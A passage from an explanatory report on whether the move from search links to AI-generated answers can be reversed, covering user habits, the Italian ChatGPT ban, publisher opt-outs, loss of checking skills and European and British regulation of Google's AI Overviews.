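However, adult communities are an imperfect comparison. New age checks, or a decision by Google to rank Reddit's general communities higher in ordinary search results, would look like an effect of AI Overviews. Comments also measure visits only indirectly, because most people read without posting.

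The extra benefit for communities based on experience mostly disappeared after Google launched AI Mode. It turned slightly negative for comments and shrank by 59% for the number of people commenting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who can ask follow-up questions on Google have less need to read the original discussion.

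## Judging whether the change can be reversed

Some parts of the shift to AI answers would be easier to reverse than others. Google could quickly remove its AI summaries, but a newspaper that closed after losing its readers would probably stay closed. People's habits, the design of search products, the supply of sources and readers' skill at checking information could each return to what they were without the others doing so.

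Reversing the change is also different from correcting its faults. If Google hid AI Overviews and people went back to choosing from links, that would reverse the change for those searches. Adding an accurate link to every statement in a summary would correct a fault, but people would still get an AI answer.

### The argument that answer-first habits will lock in

Aral and colleagues argue that there is little time to act. They describe the move from links to answers as path dependent, meaning that early choices make later alternatives harder to reach. First, billions of people get used to reading an answer before anything else. Publishers, technology companies and governments then organise themselves around that habit. A publisher might write for AI products instead of visitors, and a search company might stop improving its links. Going back would then require all of them to change at once.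 Aral and colleagues assume that AI search will continue, and want rules for it before it becomes this hard to reverse.

This is a forecast. Their data track how quickly Google expanded AI Overviews but don't measure whether people would object to losing them.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which hid AI Overviews, partly tests the first step. People without the summaries opened more websites and were just as satisfied with Google, and hardly anyone noticed a difference. A second experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, also found that people visited more outside sites when an extension hid the summaries, according to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both*. So people quickly go back to clicking, at least on Google's results page.

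But someone who opens ChatGPT on purpose would notice if it disappeared. The experiments also lasted only weeks, and habits may take longer to form and fade. The early users described by UCLA Anderson Review didn't start searching less until about five months after they started using chatbots.

The later steps of the argument concern companies and publishers, which these experiments didn't cover. Users' indifference could contribute to lock-in, because people who don't miss AI summaries may not object to them either, which would leave the decision to Google.

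### What people do when they lose access

Habits would have recovered fully if people who lost AI went back to searching and clicking as much as similar people who had never used it. A simple measure is:

recovery = (level after losing AI − level with AI) ÷ (level of people who never had AI − level with AI)

Suppose households that never used a chatbot make 35 searches a week, and households that use one make 21. If the second group makes 28 after losing the chatbot, it has closed 7 searches of the 14-search gap, a recovery of 50%.

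Italy came close to such a test when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using the public records of more than 8,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the first two working days after the block, programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation became less likely to release a new version of a program. Their chance of doing so on a given day fell by about 1.2 percentage points, which is about half the average of 2.4%. Their total activity did not detectably change, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

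Over the next three working days, the difference in releases was no longer detectable. The programmers may have remembered how to manage without ChatGPT, but many Italians were also getting around the block. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and use of the anonymity network Tor both rose after the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, also kept working.

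*Beyond Code* (2025), which used a different measure, estimated that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. This probably understates the effect on developers who lost access, because the average includes those who bypassed the ban.

Both studies of the ban measured programming, so they provide little evidence about how people look things up. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people had relied on it for long. Still, the ban suggests that blocking one product nationally is a poor way to restore old habits when people can reach it by other routes.

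Countries without AI Overviews provide a different kind of evidence. In autumn 2025, Aral and colleagues found none in France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba. In Iceland, where nearly everyone is online, only 7.4% of the test searches produced one. Google has since launched AI Overviews in France, on July 22, 2026, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026).

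These places can show how people search without summaries, but not how people would search after losing them. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* cites a comparison with the same limit. After ChatGPT's release, questions on Stack Overflow fell by 16% in English, while researchers saw no such effect in Russian or Chinese, the main languages of two countries where ChatGPT was unavailable. People who never got the chatbot kept asking other people, but we can't infer from this whether English speakers would do so again if they lost access to it.

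Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite of a ban. For a week in March 2026, they sent one group of Americans to Google's AI Mode for nearly all their searches. Search sessions on Google fell by 0.92 a day, from an average of 4.0, and the share of people using Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo rose by 11.2 percentage points. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and usefulness fell. Of the 309 people who answered an open question, 47 said they had trouble reaching particular websites. People who choose AI Mode might react differently, but many of these users still wanted links.

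Most ChatGPT users haven't given up search engines either. Search Engine Journal reports that the analytics company Similarweb found 95% of them also visited Google, in both September 2025 and May 2026. This is weak evidence of a search habit, because someone who uses Google once a month to find a shop's opening hours is counted. Still, few people would have to relearn how to use a search engine.

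A better test would follow people who have relied on AI answers for a year or more, remove the tools from a randomly chosen half for several months, and record searches and clicks on phones as well as computers. If recovery stayed well below 100%, that would support the lock-in argument.

### Switching the summaries off

Product design is technically the easiest part to reverse. Google could hide AI Overviews from everyone, as Agarwal and Sen's extension did for some people. Less drastically, it could show links by default and a summary only on request.

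Users can already avoid AI summaries in some ways. In May 2024 Google added a "Web" filter that shows only links, but people have to select it for each search. Microsoft removed Bing's setting for turning off AI responses during 2025, PPC Land reports. Adding "-ai" to a Bing search now returns results without a summary, as a Microsoft executive explained on LinkedIn. Microsoft also offers a browser extension with an on-off switch, but installing it makes Bing the default search engine.

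Even a reliable count of the people who use these controls would be hard to interpret. Few people will find a search command that appears mainly in a LinkedIn discussion, so low use wouldn't mean that everyone else likes the summaries. Nor could we infer much about the average person from high use, since people who look for a way to turn off AI answers probably dislike them more than most people do.

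Google is moving further towards AI answers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that Google decided in May 2026 to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single experience. That month Google also announced that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and that people who use its AI features search more. It has not published the data needed to check the second claim.

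Google's shift to AI search has not extended to making AI Mode the default in Chrome. When a test version of the browser included an option that sent searches straight to AI Mode, a Google vice president called the option an error and the company said it had no plans to make AI Mode the default, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported in June.

The obstacle is therefore commercial. Google could find out what users want by randomly giving some of them a page with a "Show summary" button and counting how often they press it. An independent team could run a similar test with a browser extension, but it could only test people willing to install one.

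### Whether lost sources come back

The supply of sources would recover if publishers reopened, volunteers returned and websites let AI companies' crawlers back in. The last of these is the easiest, because a website can lift a block by changing a few lines in a file. Volunteers need time and a reason to return, and a closed publisher needs money, staff and readers, who may have gone elsewhere. Restoring traffic could therefore bring back blocked pages within days but do nothing for an outlet that shut two years earlier.

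Some communities may have little to recover from. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot can answer directly with communities less exposed to competition from chatbots. After ChatGPT's launch, monthly posts in the first group rose by 5.1% relative to the second. The estimate is compatible with a range from a 3.4% fall to a 13.5% rise, so it rules out a loss as large as Stack Overflow's 25%. This result conflicts with earlier research by Gao and Hahn, who reported an 8.3% fall in Reddit communities that give advice.

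Christian Van Thillo, who chairs the European Publishers Council, said the damage from AI Overviews and AI Mode would be "structural and irreversible" if Google's practices continued, PYMNTS reports. The council has filed a complaint against Google and has an interest in describing the damage that way. But the claim is plausible for small outlets, because an outlet that closes loses its reporters and regular readers.

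Evidence on volunteers would be easier to collect than evidence on closed outlets. For example, researchers could check whether people post more questions on Stack Overflow on days when ChatGPT is down. An increase would mean that the people asking questions still remember the site, but researchers would need months of higher traffic to find out whether the experts who used to answer would return.

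### Whether people lose the skill of checking

People may check less because AI answers are usually good enough. If so, they could start checking again whenever they needed to. But if they have forgotten how to check, or never learned, they would be worse off without AI than people were before it arrived.

Experiments on other skills give reason for concern. In a study of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with a standard chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but scored 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The students who scored worse had probably failed to learn the material rather than lost a skill they once had.

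A study of Polish doctors comes closer to measuring a loss of skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI help before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found a type of growth that can become cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall, and it covered only a few months in each period.

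Neither result applies directly to checking sources. Someone who reads AI answers all day still opens websites, and the most useful habits, such as searching for a site's name, are simple. The experiments on AI answers and decisions mostly tested people in a single session, which is too short to reveal a slow decline.

Teaching can make people better at checking information online. In a study that Sam Wineburg and colleagues published in 2022, high-school teachers in one American school district gave six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading. Their 271 students became better at judging online sources than 228 similar students in ordinary classes. But the lessons predated ChatGPT, and a student who has learned to investigate an unfamiliar website may not think to do the same with a confidently worded paragraph that has no author.

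Knowing how to check is also not enough. The chatbot that coached people to examine health sources did not get them to search more, partly because they wanted a quick answer. Aral and colleagues want schools, hospitals and courts to require opening two primary sources, which could help people who have the skill but rarely use it.

People's skill at checking online information before chatbots is a low target, since even historians could fall for an official-looking website. Good training could make people better at checking than they were in 2022, even if they never return to their old search habits.

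To separate loss of skill from loss of motivation, researchers could assign people to use either AI answers or ordinary links for a year, then test everyone without AI and pay them for correct judgements. If the AI group did worse despite the payment, it would have lost some skill. A few lessons and a second test would then show how easily people get it back.

### Opt-outs, investigations and licences

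Regulators have mostly tried to give publishers more control, not to remove AI summaries. The main measures stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it does about AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| British publisher rule | Mostly in force since December 3 | Lets publishers keep their pages out |
| British "user choice" rule for Google search | Proposed; responses published October 26 | Nothing yet |
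| European Union antitrust investigation | Opened December 2025; still open at the end of October 2026 | Could lead to binding changes or fines |
| European Union decision on Google's own services | Adopted July 23, 2026, with a €460 million fine | Nothing; the decision doesn't cover them |

The British publisher rule comes from the country's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Its *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated June 3, requires Google to let publishers stop their pages being used to train its AI models or ground their answers. Google may not rank those publishers lower in ordinary results for doing so, or get the same content from somewhere else. It must also credit sources clearly and give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI features. The rule covers answers shown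 to people in the United Kingdom and runs until October 10, 2030, unless the CMA changes or revokes it. Google has until March 3, 2027, to provide controls for individual pages.

Google made an opt-out available worldwide on August 31. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a site that uses it gets no traffic from the AI features, but its ranking elsewhere doesn't suffer. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) explains that publishers have to leave all of Google's AI search features or none. In November many were waiting for figures on the clicks those features bring, which Google had to give British publishers by December 3. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the website Trusted Reviews. The effect of opting out had therefore not been measured.

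The main difficulty is that Google can write a summary from other sites if one publisher opts out, and better figures won't change that. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside AI Overviews accounted for about 8% of clicks, while the summaries cut organic clicks by 39.8%, by the revised estimate. A typical publisher that opts out alone would lose its share of the clicks from those links and regain few of its lost organic clicks. If enough publishers left for Google to stop showing a summary, organic clicks on those searches would rise by about 66% (0.398 ÷ 0.602). Each publisher might therefore stay in even if all of them would gain by leaving together. A publisher with exclusive information is in a better position, because Google may have no other page to summarise.

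Controls for individual pages could at last allow good evidence on the effects of opting out. A newspaper could withhold a random half of its articles and compare visits to the two halves. This would measure what one publisher gains or loses, but not what would happen if every publisher opted out.

The European Commission is investigating whether Google unfairly used publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them or letting them refuse, Fortune (2025) reported. The investigation has no legal deadline, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. The European Publishers Council (2026) filed a formal complaint on February 10, and five French publishing and digital marketing groups announced another on October 29 but published no traffic figures. Over the summer the Commission asked publishers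 whether they would use Google's opt-out and what would persuade them to. Their answers matter because Google could argue that the opt-out already solves the problem.

A fine in that case could reach 10% of Google's annual worldwide revenue, though actual fines are usually far below the maximum. The Commission's July decision, made under a different law, found that Google Search favoured the company's own shopping, travel and other services. The €460 million fine was 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). That implies a turnover of about €354 billion, so a 10% fine would be about €35 billion.

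In the United States, the online study service Chegg sued Google over AI Overviews in February 2025, and Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, did the same that September. Both argued that Google in effect required websites to supply content for its AI answers if they wanted to appear in search. Evidence of lost visits helps such a case but isn't enough to win it. Agarwal and Sen note that their experiment doesn't define the relevant market, establish that Google shut out competitors, or settle whether a summary is too similar to a copyrighted article.

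Licensing is the other main response. The CMA expects its opt-out to strengthen publishers in negotiations with Google, since they can now refuse to supply content and still appear in ordinary results. Deals can be lucrative for large publishers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1% of the *Times*'s revenue. But a licence doesn't bring back readers, and Agarwal and Sen warn that publishers could come to depend on Google's payments as they once depended on its traffic. They suggest this may be why Reddit has hesitated to renew its deal.

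### Corrections that could speed up the change

Some improvements to AI answers would make a reversal less likely. If AI Overviews became more accurate and linked every claim to the right passage, readers would have more reason to trust them and less need to open the source. Someone who wants to know when to get a tetanus booster would benefit, but the website that explains this could lose visitors.

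Other corrections might help readers and publishers. Aral and colleagues propose a minimum number of prominent, varied links in answers about public health, civic information and emergencies. They also want regulators to require audited reports on how often AI answers appear, how many people click through and how many claims lack support. Such reports would let outsiders check Google's statements about traffic without waiting for another experiment.

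Moving summaries below the first few links could partly reverse the change. Only summaries at the top of the page reduced clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, so the move might restore many visits and still give people a quick answer. But Google chose where the summaries appeared, so settling the question would take a test that assigned positions at random.

Opt-outs could help publishers but harm readers. If the best sources withdrew and Google kept showing summaries, it would have to write them from the remaining sources. Agarwal and Sen warn that the summaries could get worse, and people who had stopped opening links might not notice.
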